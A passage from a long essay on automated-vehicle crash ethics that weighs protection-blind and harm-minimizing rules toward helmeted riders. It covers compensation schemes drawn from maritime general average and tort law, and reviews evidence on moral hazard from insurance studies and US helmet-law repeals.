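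A rule that always requires the same maneuver ignores much more than protection. If five people are ahead and one is to the side, a car that always brakes in lane may hit the five. A rule that ignores only protection could still spare a larger group, or a child, if the law allowed this.

### Avoidable injuries and hidden clues

The main drawback of ignoring protection is that some people will suffer injuries that the car could have prevented. In the first worked example, tossing a coin instead of hitting the helmeted rider leads to five or six more deaths in every hundred crashes where only one of the two riders wears a helmet. Those people would die even if the rule saved more people elsewhere by encouraging helmet use.

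A rule that ignores helmets does less extra harm if it succeeds in getting riders to wear them. When every rider wears one, the car never has to choose between a rider with a helmet and a rider without, so ignoring helmets adds no harm. The extra harm arises because some riders go without a helmet whatever the rule is, perhaps because they can't afford one or strongly dislike them. It is therefore greatest where the rule has the least effect on whether people wear helmets.

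Hiding the helmet from the car is also difficult. Even if the word "helmet" is deleted from the training data, a learned model can still detect helmets from images of riders' heads. Without those images, it can use other clues, such as the type of vehicle. Suppose, as before, that the harm is 60 units with a helmet and 100 without. If 90% of people on touring motorcycles wear helmets but only 50% of people on scooters do, the average harm is 64 on a touring motorcycle and 80 on a scooter. Choosing between the two, a harm-minimizing model that recognizes the vehicle but not the helmet would always hit the touring rider.

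| What the car does when it must hit a touring rider or a scooter rider | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 72 |
| Goes by the type of vehicle | 64 |
| Goes by the helmets themselves | 62 |

The clue recovers eight of the ten units that the car gave up by ignoring helmets. It also barely weakens the incentive to wear a helmet, because a touring rider who takes one off is just as likely to be hit as before. But it is unfair to touring riders, who are hit because people like them tend to be careful. In one pair out of twenty, the car would hit a bareheaded touring rider instead of a helmeted scooter rider, which is the worst choice by any standard.

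A designer could limit such clues by giving the part of the software that estimates harm only a broad category, such as "motorcyclist", and the speed and angle of the collision. Testers could then show the whole system pairs of scenes that differ only in the helmet and check that the car makes the same choice. They would need to label helmets in the test data, even though the car must not use that information. Hölzer makes a similar point about skin tone and body size, where unequal treatment can stay hidden unless developers compare results for different groups.

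Car safety ratings are harder to hide from a self-driving car than helmets are. The car has to measure another vehicle's size to steer around it, and if its software also recognizes the make and approximate age, it could estimate how well that vehicle protects its occupants without access to the rating.

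## The case for minimizing harm and paying whoever is hit

If a car ignores helmets when choosing whom to hit, careful riders don't lose by being careful, but some crashes cause worse injuries. The fifth position is to minimize harm and compensate whoever the car hits. This is meant to avoid those worse injuries by separating who suffers the collision from who bears the loss.

### Throwing cargo overboard

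Shipowners and merchants long ago separated the choice of what to sacrifice from the question of who bears the loss. When a ship is in danger of sinking, its master may throw part of the cargo overboard to save the rest. Under the principle of *general average*, everyone whose property was at risk shares the loss in proportion to the value of their property. The principle appears in the Digest, the collection of Roman legal writing that Justinian issued in 533.

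Suppose the ship is worth 600, A's cargo 300 and B's cargo 100, and the master throws B's cargo into the sea. The loss is 100 out of a total of 1,000, so everyone bears a tenth of what they had at stake. The shipowner pays B 60, A pays B 30, and B bears the remaining 10. If the others repaid B in full, B would do better than the owners whose property survived. The *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* (2016), the standard modern version of the principle, therefore require the adjuster to include the value of sacrificed cargo when working out each owner's share.

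Sharing the loss also makes the owners agree about what to throw away. If losing either cargo would save the ship and the master chose A's, the loss would be 300, of which the shipowner would bear 180, A 90 and B 30. B would prefer to lose B's own cheaper cargo, because B would then bear only 10. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans and Other Rescuers*, concluded that a concern with efficiency had heavily influenced this part of the law, including traditional maritime law.

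The rules also deal with carelessness and dishonesty. An owner gets nothing for jettisoned cargo unless it was stowed according to the custom of the trade. An owner who declares goods worth 100 at 60 receives compensation based on 60 if the master sacrifices them, but contributes based on 100 if they survive. Someone whose fault caused the emergency can still claim a contribution, although the others may sue separately over the fault.

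A helmeted rider resembles B, because the car picks the rider with the least to lose. But the owners on a ship agreed to share losses. CMI (2016), the international maritime law body that updates the rules, stresses that they are not a treaty and take effect only when people write them into shipping contracts. Two motorcyclists and the owner of a passing car have no such contract. The rules also cover only property, which money can usually replace, and have no clause for sharing the loss if the master throws a sailor overboard.

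### The paradox of compensation

Paying victims creates a problem that Robert Cooter, an American legal economist, called the *paradox of compensation*. The person who causes a harm should pay for all of it, or they will take too little care. But a victim who is fully compensated has no financial reason to take care. Cooter's article on the paradox, reprinted in *Unity in tort, contract, and property* (2010), extends the problem beyond accidents. For instance, a company that expects full damages if a supplier breaks a contract has little reason to avoid relying too heavily on that supplier.

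Kaplan (2018), in *In Defense of Compensation*, replies that self-protection is not always worth encouraging. He imagines a farmer, Emma, whose neighbor's cattle will do $5,000 of damage to her crops. Emma could fence her farm for $1,000, or the rancher could fence in the cattle for $1,500. On the usual view, the law should leave Emma uncompensated because she can prevent the damage more cheaply. But if she builds a fence, the cattle may wander on and trample someone else's field. The damage is then still $5,000, and Emma's fence brings the total to $6,000. If other farmers build fences too, each of them spends $1,000. If victims can instead count on compensation, Emma doesn't build a fence, the rancher builds one to avoid paying, and the total is $1,500.

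Kaplan finds the same pattern in heavier cars. He cites research suggesting that the extra weight gives no protection in a crash with an immovable object, so it helps its owner only in crashes where it also hurts somebody else. Compensation weakens the reason to buy such a car.

Under the harm-minimizing rule, a helmet draws harm toward its wearer, whereas Emma's fence diverts it away from her. Without compensation, Emma therefore spends too much on protection and the rider spends too little. Full payment corrects both mistakes because neither of them then cares where the harm falls. In the earlier example, where a helmet cost its wearer 0.15 a year, 25% of riders gave up helmets because cars aimed at riders who wore them. If the victims of forced choices were fully paid, being targeted would no longer leave those riders worse off. A helmet would still save its wearer 0.4 a year in ordinary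 accidents, so everyone would wear one, and the yearly cost would fall from 1.125 to 1.05.

So Kaplan's case for compensation still holds when the direction of the harm is reversed. But the paradox remains, because full payment also removes the rider's reason to value the milder injury that a helmet brings in a forced choice. Kaplan accepts that most protection partly reduces harm and partly shifts it, and suggests that this is why courts limit what careless victims can recover.

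### A fixed payment

The paradox matters when ordinary accidents alone don't justify a helmet. Suppose the burden of wearing one rises from 0.15 to 0.5 a year. A crash still does 100 units of harm without a helmet and 60 with one, and ordinary accidents and forced choices each still have a 1% chance of happening in a year. The helmet saves 0.4 a year in ordinary accidents, 0.1 less than its burden. Riders will wear one only if it also saves them more than 0.1 a year in forced choices.

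Under the protection-blind rule, the helmet saves another 0.2 a year, so everyone wears one, and the cost per rider is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.40. Under the harm-minimizing rule without payment, the helmet makes forced choices worse for its wearer, so nobody wears one, and the cost is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.50. If each victim is paid for their actual harm, forced choices no longer affect whether a rider wears a helmet. The helmet still isn't worth wearing for ordinary accidents alone, so the cost stays at 1.50, though someone else now bears a third of it.

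The law could instead require a fixed payment, D, to whichever rider the car hits, whether or not that rider wears a helmet. The table shows a rider's expected loss in a forced choice, net of the payment.

| Other rider | Loss with a helmet | Loss without a helmet | Gain from wearing a helmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helmet | 60 − D | 50 − D/2 | D/2 − 10 |
| Helmet | 30 − D/2 | 0 | D/2 − 30 |

If a share m of riders wear helmets, the average gain is D/2 − 10 − 20m. Over a year, the helmet is therefore worth

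0.4 + 0.01 × (D/2 − 10 − 20m) − 0.5

Now let D equal the average harm that riders on the road would suffer in a crash, which is 100 − 40m. The expression becomes 0.3 − 0.4m. Riders take up helmets until 75% wear one, and D settles at 70. Per rider, ordinary accidents then cost 0.70, forced choices 0.3125 and helmets 0.375, for a total of 1.3875.

| Rule | Paid to a helmeted victim | Paid to a bareheaded victim | Share wearing helmets | Yearly cost per rider |
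|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection-blind, no payment | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.40 |
| Harm-minimizing, no payment | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.50 |
| Harm-minimizing, actual harm | 60 | 100 | 0% | 1.50 |
| Harm-minimizing, fixed payment | 70 | 70 | 75% | 1.3875 |

The fixed payment works because it doesn't depend on whether the victim wore a helmet. If a helmet cuts a rider's injury from 100 to 60, compensation for actual harm also falls by 40, so the rider gains nothing. A fixed payment stays at 70, so the rider keeps the whole benefit of the milder injury. The helmet still makes its wearer more likely to be hit, but a wearer who is hit now receives 70 for an injury of 60.

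Setting D at the average harm gives riders exactly the right incentive in this example. In a forced choice, one more helmet prevents 40 units of harm if the other rider is bareheaded, but none if the other rider already has a helmet, because the car would have hit that rider and done 60 units of harm anyway. The average benefit to everyone is 40 − 40m, which is also what the rider gains when D is 100 − 40m. The fixed payment can do better than the protection-blind rule even with fewer helmets, because a harm-minimizing car avoids the worse injury if at least one of the two riders wears a helmet.

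Splitting the loss as shipowners do would work less well. If the spared rider paid half the victim's actual harm, each rider would get only half the benefit of their own helmet. Half of riders would wear one, and the cost would be 1.40, the same as under the protection-blind rule.

Small mistakes in setting D do little damage. An official who based D on injury claims instead of on helmet use on the road would set it too low, because a harm-minimizing car mostly hits people who are wearing helmets. Helmet use would then settle at about 63%, with a cost of 1.39.

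The result depends on strong assumptions. Riders must know the odds and respond to them. The payment must always arrive, cost nothing to deliver, and cover forced choices but not ordinary accidents. Whoever funds it must not charge riders more or less for wearing a helmet. Most importantly, money must be able to make up for the injury. The calculation leaves a helmeted rider whom the car hits 10 units better off, but few people with an injury as serious as a broken pelvis would agree that they were.

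If forced choices are much rarer than in this example, compensation matters mainly because it is fairer to the person the car hits, and it costs little because there are few people to pay.

### Who would pay

Ordinary negligence law would often leave the helmeted rider without compensation. If the car could not have avoided a collision and chose the less harmful one, its maker and owner may not have been at fault. Compensating every victim requires either strict liability or a public fund.

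Under Shavell's proposal for automated vehicles, the owner or manufacturer is strictly liable but pays the state, so victims have to rely on their own insurance. He considers insurance a cheaper way to compensate people than lawsuits. He favors strict liability because it rewards every improvement in safety, even when a court could not judge whether the improvement was needed, as with sensors that detect black ice. A manufacturer that paid for each forced choice would have a reason to build cars that face fewer of them.

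For motorcyclists, though, a payment to the state is the same as no payment, and in the example nobody would wear a helmet. Private insurance might not help. An insurer that set premiums according to expected claims would charge riders extra for the added collisions that come with wearing a helmet, which would bring back the original penalty for wearing one.

Shavell says that his rule could in principle apply to motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians too, as long as each party to an accident bears the full loss. In the helmet example, if the car did 60 units of harm to one rider, the spared rider would pay 60 to the state. Both riders would then want to reduce the harm, whichever of them the car hit, and helmet use would again reach 75%. But it would be hard to explain to a rider who was neither hurt nor at fault why they owed the state the full price of someone else's injury.

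De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021) keep compensation for victims in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, which models a market where people choose between driving themselves and buying an automated car whose manufacturer takes over responsibility for accidents. In their main model, strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers does best. Under negligence, human drivers can avoid liability by being careful, so they no longer need to buy an automated car to avoid it. Fewer people buy one, and the manufacturer has less reason to invest in safety. But they find the comparison more balanced when victims can also prevent accidents, because negligence gives victims a reason to be careful that compensation would weaken (the paradox of compensation).

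### Fragile victims and unbelted passengers

Existing law comes close to making wrongdoers pay for the actual harm they cause. Under the *eggshell plaintiff rule*, a wrongdoer must pay for the victim's whole injury, even if an ordinary person would hardly have been hurt. Calandrillo and Buehler (2013), in *Eggshell Economics*, trace the American rule to an 1891 Wisconsin case. A 12-year-old boy kicked a 14-year-old classmate in the shin. The kick aggravated an earlier injury that the younger boy didn't know about, and the classmate was permanently disabled. The court held the younger boy liable for all of the harm.

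If the rule applied to cars under strict liability, hitting the helmeted rider would cost the company 60 and hitting the bareheaded one would cost it 100. A company that cared only about limiting these payments would therefore program its cars to minimize harm. A fixed payment of 70 for either rider would remove this motive, so a regulator would have to require the harm-minimizing choice. Alternatively, the company could pay the actual harm into a fund that gave every victim 70. With 75% of riders in helmets, the company would pay in an average of 62.5 per crash, leaving the fund short by an average of 7.5.

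Calandrillo and Buehler object that the eggshell rule discourages fragile people from protecting themselves. In their example, a dog owner spends $20 on care, which leaves a 5% chance that the dog bites someone. A bite does $100 of harm to nine people in ten but $10,000 to the tenth, so the expected total cost is $74.50. If fragile people bought bite-proof trousers for $200, the harm would always be $100, and the expected total cost would fall to $45. But fragile people have no financial reason to buy them if the owner is strictly liable for the full injury. The problem doesn't arise under a well-run negligence rule, because victims then bear their own losses.

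They propose that wrongdoers pay only for the harm an average victim would foreseeably suffer, with insurance covering the rest. Alternatively, they suggest charging wrongdoers that average even when the victim is unusually sturdy. The sturdy victim would receive only their actual loss, and the surplus would go into a fund for fragile victims.

This closely resembles the fixed payment, but it would affect helmet use differently. A helmeted victim would receive 60, and the fund would use the other 10 of the 70 to help bring bareheaded victims up to 100. Everyone would be compensated for their actual harm, so nobody in the example would wear a helmet. The fixed payment encourages helmets only because careful riders keep the surplus and careless ones bear the shortfall. That works for helmets, which people can choose to wear, but it would be cruel to someone with brittle bones, who would receive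 70 for an injury of 100 and could do nothing about it.

Courts have another way to distinguish between the two. In the *seat-belt defense*, a defendant argues that an unbelted victim should not be compensated for injuries that a belt would have prevented. Some American states accept the defense and others reject it. Under a helmet version, a victim without a helmet would receive only 60, the harm they would have suffered with a helmet on, and would bear the other 40 themselves.

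In the example, this persuades half of riders to wear helmets and lowers the cost to 1.40. The effect is limited because a bareheaded rider bears the extra 40 only if the car hits them, which never happens when the other rider wears a helmet. If a court went further and gave bareheaded victims nothing, 80% of riders would wear helmets and the cost would be 1.388, almost as low as with the fixed payment. But the most badly injured people would then get no compensation, including those who could not afford a helmet.

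### When money falls short

Compensation schemes are weakest when the victim dies. A payment to the rider's family may matter a great deal to them, and to the rider beforehand, but it can't restore what the rider lost. Suppose four in ten victims die whatever they are wearing, and riders place no value on money paid after their death. A payment of 70 is then worth 42 to them in advance. If the law keeps the payment at 70, helmet use falls to 5% and the yearly cost rises to about 1.49, hardly better than with no payment. If the law raises the payment to match the new average harm, helmet use recovers only to 31%. Larger payments could restore the incentive to wear a helmet, but they would overpay survivors and still not compensate the riders who die.

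Some operators will also be unable to pay. Calandrillo and Buehler point out that someone with $5,000 in assets has no more reason to avoid doing $100,000 of harm than to avoid doing $5,000. Compulsory insurance helps, and most American states require drivers to have it, but only up to specified amounts. Riders would also take into account the risk of not being paid. In the example, nobody wears a helmet for a fixed payment they value at less than 40, so an even chance of collecting 70 is not enough.

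Compensating victims through lawsuits is expensive. Calandrillo and Buehler cite a 2003 estimate that accident victims receive only 46 cents of every dollar that defendants pay in judgments and settlements. The fixed payments in the example come to 0.35 per rider per year, so delivering them at that rate would cost another 0.41 and bring the total to about 1.80, well above the 1.50 for harm minimization with no payment. To do better than the protection-blind rule, a scheme would have to keep its overheads below about 4% of what it paid out. A fixed sum should be much cheaper to deliver than ordinary damages, because nobody has to prove how badly the victim was hurt, but 4% would still be hard to meet. Many victims would also never claim. Kaplan cites a 2002 estimate that only 2% of Americans injured in accidents sue.

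Shavell's version has the opposite problem. The money goes to the state, so victims have no reason to report an accident, and everyone involved would save money by hiding it. He expects automated vehicles to solve this by recording their movements electronically. The same records could help show whether a crash was a forced choice and so qualified for the fixed payment.

Finally, payment affects how far people travel. Each rider costs 1.3875 on average. With the fixed payment, riders bear 1.0375 of that and the operators of automated cars bear the other 0.35. Operators therefore have a reason to limit their trips, which they lacked when riders bore the whole injury, and riders have less reason to limit theirs.

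It also matters how the person in the car is charged for the operator's share. Shavell expects manufacturers to charge owners by the mile, because manufacturers can observe how far each car goes and what its accidents are likely to cost. De Chiara and colleagues assume that buyers pay a single price in advance. In their model, people then use their cars as much as they can, since another trip adds nothing to their bill. De Chiara and colleagues would make the user pay a third party, such as the state, after each accident, on top of what the manufacturer pays the victim. For people to drive the right amount, that charge would have to vary with the quality of the car's technology.

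## Do people protect themselves less when protection pays less?

The incentive objection holds only if riders respond to the car's rule. Riders have not yet lived under a public rule of this kind, so the evidence has to come from other situations where precaution became less worthwhile.

Insurance is the closest comparison because it can cause moral hazard. A household with flood insurance, for example, has less reason to waterproof its cellar. Economists call this *ex ante* moral hazard because it happens before any loss. *The impact of health insurance on self-protection of Chinese rural residents* distinguishes it from *ex post* moral hazard, in which insured people use more medical care once they are ill, rather than taking fewer precautions beforehand.

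The comparison is imperfect because insurance lowers the cost of being harmed, while the harm-minimizing rule raises a protected person's chance of being harmed. An insured household that waterproofs its cellar loses at most the price of the work, but under the rule a rider who wears a helmet can end up worse off than one who doesn't. Insurance also pays money, whereas the helmet and the rule both affect a rider's risk of injury. Riders may care more about a small increase in that risk than drivers care about who pays a repair bill.

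### Drivers who gain insurance

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period when most states began to require car insurance. Insured drivers who injure someone can have their insurer pay, so in theory they drive less carefully.

Cohen and Dehejia tested this by using the new laws as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes how many people have insurance but doesn't otherwise affect deaths. They needed one because dangerous roads might themselves lead people to buy insurance, which would skew a simple comparison of places with many and few uninsured drivers. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each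 point by which that share fell.

That is a surprisingly large effect. If the newly insured drivers had been no more dangerous than average, 1% of drivers would have accounted for about 1% of deaths. To raise the total by 2%, they would have had to become three times as dangerous. Even if they had started three times as dangerous as average, their risk would have had to rise by two-thirds. Many of them probably had little to lose in a lawsuit, since people with few assets often have good reason not to buy liability insurance.

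The estimate is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. If the laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, and each point meant 2% more deaths, deaths should have risen by about 5%. But Cohen and Dehejia found no clear effect of compulsory insurance when they looked at deaths directly. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully and offset the carelessness of the newly insured. That may be right, but such an offset would be hard to distinguish from insurance having no effect on how people drive.

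They found a second sign of moral hazard in *no-fault* laws, which make each driver's own insurer pay for injuries and restrict lawsuits against whoever caused the crash. Deaths were about 6% higher under no-fault than under compulsory insurance alone. The estimate was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when they considered only a four-year window around each change in the law.

Other researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault between 1982 and 1994. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001) found no evidence of an increase in the 16 states that adopted it between 1971 and 1976. Cohen and Dehejia mention a 1982 study that found an increase and a 1986 study that repeated the analysis with more years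 of data and found the opposite. *On the Road Again* found that traffic death rates were higher where states had raised the minimum insurance drivers must carry.

Driving provides some evidence of moral hazard, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The parallel to helmets is also loose, because liability insurance weakens a driver's reason to protect other people, whereas riders wear helmets to protect themselves.

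### Cautious people buy more insurance

Flood insurance is a closer parallel, because households are protecting their own property. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, applied four statistical models to surveys from Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard.

The Wharton Risk Center's *Characteristics and Protective Behaviors of Hazard Insurance Purchasers* (2017) describes the surveys behind this finding and a related study. About 2,000 Germans near the Elbe and Danube answered questions after floods in 2002, 2005 and 2006, and 42% had flood insurance. In the United States, interviewers telephoned 1,698 coastal residents in the three days before each of three hurricanes was due. Another survey covered more than 1,000 New York City homeowners about six months after Hurricane Sandy. Among these homeowners, 42% of those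 with flood insurance had taken long-term measures such as raising their electrical installations, compared with 30% of those without.

Insured people were therefore better prepared than uninsured people, the reverse of what moral hazard predicts. But insurance may still have made them less careful than they would have been without it. Cautious people may both buy insurance and protect their homes, and this *selection* can hide moral hazard. The table uses invented numbers for 200 households, half of them cautious.

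| | Cautious households | Other households | Share of the whole group that took measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 80, of which 50% took measures | 20, of which 10% took measures | 42% |
| Uninsured | 20, of which 62% took measures | 80, of which 22% took measures | 30% |

The last column matches the New York figures exactly, even though insurance in this example makes both kinds of household 12 percentage points less likely to protect themselves. Insurance looks harmless only because most of the insured are cautious.

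*Adverse selection*, in which the people at greatest risk are the most eager to buy insurance, can also look like moral hazard. If owners of the most flood-prone houses buy the most insurance, insured people will suffer more damage even if they are just as careful as everyone else. Hudson and colleagues thought adverse selection might be present in their data.

In the New York survey, about 44% of respondents had flood insurance because they were required to buy it, and 21% had bought it by choice. Both groups were more likely than uninsured people to have taken long-term measures. The first group didn't buy insurance out of caution, so its result counts against a large hidden effect of insurance on self-protection. It doesn't rule one out, because insurance requirements tend to apply to homes in the riskiest places, whose owners have more reason to prepare.

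Insurers try to limit moral hazard with a *deductible*, the part of each loss that the customer pays. The Wharton Risk Center found that deductibles had little effect on how well people protected their homes unless the deductibles were very high. Of the American respondents with homeowners insurance, 62% did not know the size of their deductible. If most people don't know a figure printed in their own insurance policy, few riders are likely to work out how a car's software affects the value of a helmet.

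A better way to deal with selection is to follow the same people over time. *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data* (Hudson and Berghäuser, 2023) uses interviews with German households 9, 18 and 45 months after they suffered damage in a 2013 flood. Insured households added about 1.6 more low-cost measures, 1.4 more medium-cost measures and 0.9 more high-cost measures than uninsured households.

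The gap was smaller for households already insured at the previous interview, at about 0.8 for medium-cost measures and 0.4 for high-cost ones. This could be moral hazard developing slowly, or those households may have had fewer measures left to take. Hudson and Berghäuser concluded that there was no moral hazard overall.

The survey data are limited evidence on this question because only 227 of the original 1,652 households completed all three interviews. The survey also recorded only the measures people added, so it could not detect households that let their protection lapse, which is the closest household equivalent to going without a helmet.

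Hudson and Berghäuser also review laboratory experiments by Mol and colleagues, in which moral hazard did sometimes appear. It appeared when deductibles were low, and it was more common when damage was likely than when it was rare. If riders behave similarly, they would respond less to the car's rule because forced choices are rare.

### Health insurance and prevention

Health research has the same selection problem, since people who look after themselves may also be more eager to buy insurance. The review *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance* considers randomized experiments the most credible evidence, because they assign coverage regardless of people's habits. The best-known is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to different insurance plans between 1974 and 1982.

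The review reports that deductibles consistently reduce medical spending. This is ex post moral hazard, so it is weak evidence about prevention, but it does show that people respond to prices in some circumstances. Patients face the cost of treatment when they decide whether to have it, whereas flood deductibles matter only if a flood comes, and many homeowners have forgotten them by then. The penalty for wearing a helmet would be more like the flood deductible, since nothing would remind riders of it as they left home.

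Researchers have mostly studied prevention itself through the spread of insurance programs. *Ex-Ante Moral Hazard* (Costa-Font, Gyori and Saenz de Miera Juarez, 2026) examines Seguro Popular, a public insurance program that reached Mexican municipalities at different times during the 2000s. If insurance made people careless about their health, obesity should have risen first in the places that joined first. The study found no significant average effect on obesity or body mass index.

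*Health Insurance Protections and Ex Ante Moral Hazard in Risky Health Behaviors* (Yörük, Sabia and colleagues, 2025) found no support for moral hazard in the United States either. Stronger insurance protections may even have reduced drinking and drunk driving. One explanation the paper offers is that doctors became more willing to refer people for treatment once neither patients nor hospitals would suffer financially.

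A result of zero is hard to interpret because health insurance gives people a reason to be less careful but also gives them access to doctors who urge them to be more careful, and these effects can cancel out. A study that finds no change in obesity is therefore compatible with some moral hazard, though a large amount would be surprising. The harm-minimizing rule has no similar effect that encourages people to be more careful.

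At least one recent study found that people protected themselves less when they had subsidized insurance. *Is there an ex-ante moral hazard on Indonesia's health insurance* (Gitaharie, Nasrudin and colleagues, 2022) examined a 2014 policy that subsidized insurance for poor people. It matched similar households, compared how their behavior changed, and found that fewer people with subsidized insurance used trash cans. But trash can use is a poor measure of how carefully people protect themselves, because a household that dumps its waste also exposes its neighbors to disease.

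### What happened when states dropped helmet laws

Helmet laws provide evidence about the precaution at issue, wearing a helmet. These laws fine people who ride without one, so repealing them removes one reason to wear a helmet without changing how well it works.

On April 13, 2012, Michigan began letting riders aged 21 or over go without a helmet if they had a motorcycle license and an extra $20,000 of insurance. *The Impact of Michigan’s Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) compared police reports from the 12 months before and after the change. Among riders in crashes, helmet use fell from 93% to 71%.

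Helmet use also fell among riders aged 16 to 20, from 89% to 73%, even though the law still required them to wear helmets. They may have been copying older riders, or realized that the police could no longer tell at a glance who was breaking the law. *Motorcycle helmet laws*, a fact sheet from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), calls laws that cover only some riders practically unenforceable.

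The share of hospitalized riders with head injuries rose from 43.4% to 49.6%, and the share who needed neurosurgical procedures rose from 3.7% to 6.5%. The American College of Surgeons' *Repeal of Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws Linked to 26% Increase* (2026) reports that the helmet law repeal added $5,785 to the average cost of a crash patient's inpatient care.

The death rate among riders in crashes barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.2%, but this doesn't mean that helmets save no lives. Over the two years, 5.4% of those without helmets died, compared with 2.8% of those with them. At those rates, the fall in helmet use should have caused about 20 extra deaths on top of roughly 120 a year, an increase that ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide.

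The death rate among helmeted riders fell from 3.2% to 2.2% after the repeal. One likely reason is again selection, as the riders who chose to keep wearing helmets were more careful in other ways than those who had worn them only because of the law. For example, 45% of alcohol-impaired riders in crashes wore helmets after the repeal, compared with 84% before it.

A single year of deaths proves little about the effect of a helmet law. Nebraska stopped requiring helmets for trained riders aged 21 or over at the start of 2024. Nebraska DOT's *Nebraska Motorcycle Fatalities vs. Registrations* (2025) reports that motorcycle deaths rose from 22 in 2023 to 32 in 2024, but they had ranged from 20 to 34 over the previous nine years. Registrations went from 50,725 to 50,753, so the change had no noticeable effect on motorcycle ownership, though people may have ridden more or fewer miles.

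Louisiana repealed its motorcycle helmet law in 1999 and restored it in 2004. *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries* cites an analysis in which deaths rose after the repeal and the death rate did not return to its earlier level after the law was restored. Other trends could explain this. But if it happened partly because riders had lost the habit of wearing helmets, even a brief scare about cars that aim at helmeted riders could have lasting effects.

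Comparisons between states are consistent with the evidence from Michigan. According to IIHS, 94% of motorcyclists observed in 2023 wore helmets in states that require them for all riders, compared with 72% in other states. The American College of Surgeons reports a wider gap among crash victims in neighboring states. In North Carolina, which requires helmets for all riders, 94% wore one, compared with 47% in South Carolina, which requires them only for riders under 21.

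Most riders, then, wear a helmet for protection and would need a strong reason to stop. But a large minority wear one only while the law requires it. Those are the riders a further disincentive might affect, at least in states with helmet laws.

### Whether protected people take more risks

In risk compensation, unlike moral hazard, people take more risks because they are already well protected. It affects the helmet problem only indirectly. If riders without helmets rode more carefully to compensate, a fall in helmet use would do less damage.

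The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers compensate for safety equipment by driving less carefully. Seat belts offer a way to test this, because they protect people inside the car but not pedestrians and cyclists. If wearing a belt makes drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, ran this test on American data from 1983 to 1997. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by about 6%. They found no significant evidence of risk compensation, although belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated.

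*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. The same kind of law reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and in most analyses deaths outside the car did not change. A few analyses suggested risk compensation. For example, when populous states were given more weight, deaths outside the car tended to rise after states strengthened an existing belt law. Some compensation is therefore possible, but it is far too small to cancel the benefit of belts.

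Michigan's riders may have compensated a little, since crashes after the repeal happened on roads with slightly lower speed limits, but head injuries still rose.

Cohen and Dehejia noted that their results for insurance differed from those for seat belts. Drivers seemed to become careless when insurance protected their finances but not when a belt protected their bodies. Cohen and Dehejia left open whether the kind of loss explains the difference. If it does, evidence from insurance may lead us to overestimate how readily a rider would give up physical protection.

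### How riders might respond to a small penalty

The changes in the value of protection in these studies are far larger than a rare forced choice would produce. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year and a waterproof wall would prevent $10,000 of damage in a flood. The wall is worth $100 a year to an uninsured owner, but it may be worth almost nothing to an owner whose insurer pays for everything above a small deductible. Health insurance often removes less of the financial benefit of protection. The Chinese rural scheme, for example, paid 26.6% of hospital bills in 2008 and 45.4% in 2018. The harm-minimizing rule lowered a helmet's value to its wearer by only about 1% in the earlier example, which had one forced choice for every hundred ordinary accidents.

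If researchers struggle to detect the effects of near-total changes in financial benefit, a 1% change should have almost no effect. But the rule's benefit is also tiny when forced choices are rare. In the example, it disappears if 15 in every 10,000 riders give up their helmets, or about ten if we count only injuries and not the burden of wearing a helmet.

Michigan's repeal led about 2,200 of every 10,000 riders to stop wearing helmets. Suppose riders respond in proportion, so that a penalty a hundredth as large as the legal one affects a hundredth as many riders. The car's rule, which takes away 1% of a helmet's protection, would then lead fewer than ten in 10,000 to stop only if the legal penalty had been over 200 times as large, or worth more than twice the helmet's entire protection. A fine that a rider might never have to pay is unlikely to be worth that much. Making forced choices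 even rarer doesn't change this result, because it shrinks the rule's benefit and the penalty together.

This calculation weakens the case for the rule less than it seems to, because riders who would give up a helmet over a 1% change barely found it worth wearing. Their decision is acceptable to someone who counts comfort as well as injuries, but not to a public health official who counts only injuries.

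People are also unlikely to respond in proportion to the change in incentive. Some homeowners don't know their own deductible, so people can ignore an incentive completely, and a 1% change in a helmet's value would be much harder to notice than a deductible. People could also overreact to alarming news. The insurance studies don't show which mistake is more likely, because insurance never makes careful customers into targets.

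An experiment on the road could hardly settle the question. To detect a change in helmet use of ten riders in 10,000, researchers would need about three million riders in each group, before allowing for other influences. They would also have to tell some riders that wearing a helmet could make a car hit them, which might get people killed.

A laboratory experiment with money would be safer. In each round, participants could pay for a shield that reduced their losses. Most losses would strike at random, like ordinary accidents, but occasionally the computer would have to take money from one of two participants. In one group, it would choose between them by coin toss. In the other, it would choose whoever would lose less, usually the person with a shield. Participants would be assigned to the groups at random, so cautious people could not choose which one to join.

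The researchers would then vary how often the computer had to choose, from once per ordinary loss to once per hundred, to see whether the drop in shield purchases was proportional to that frequency or disappeared once the choice became rare. About 330 people per group would be enough to detect a fall from 75% to 65% in the share who bought a shield. Another group could read a news story about the computer's rule without being told how rarely it applied. If they went without shields while fully informed participants still bought them, publicity would be a bigger threat to self-protection than the rule's actual effect on people's risk.

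## What theft shows about harm that moves toward or away from protection

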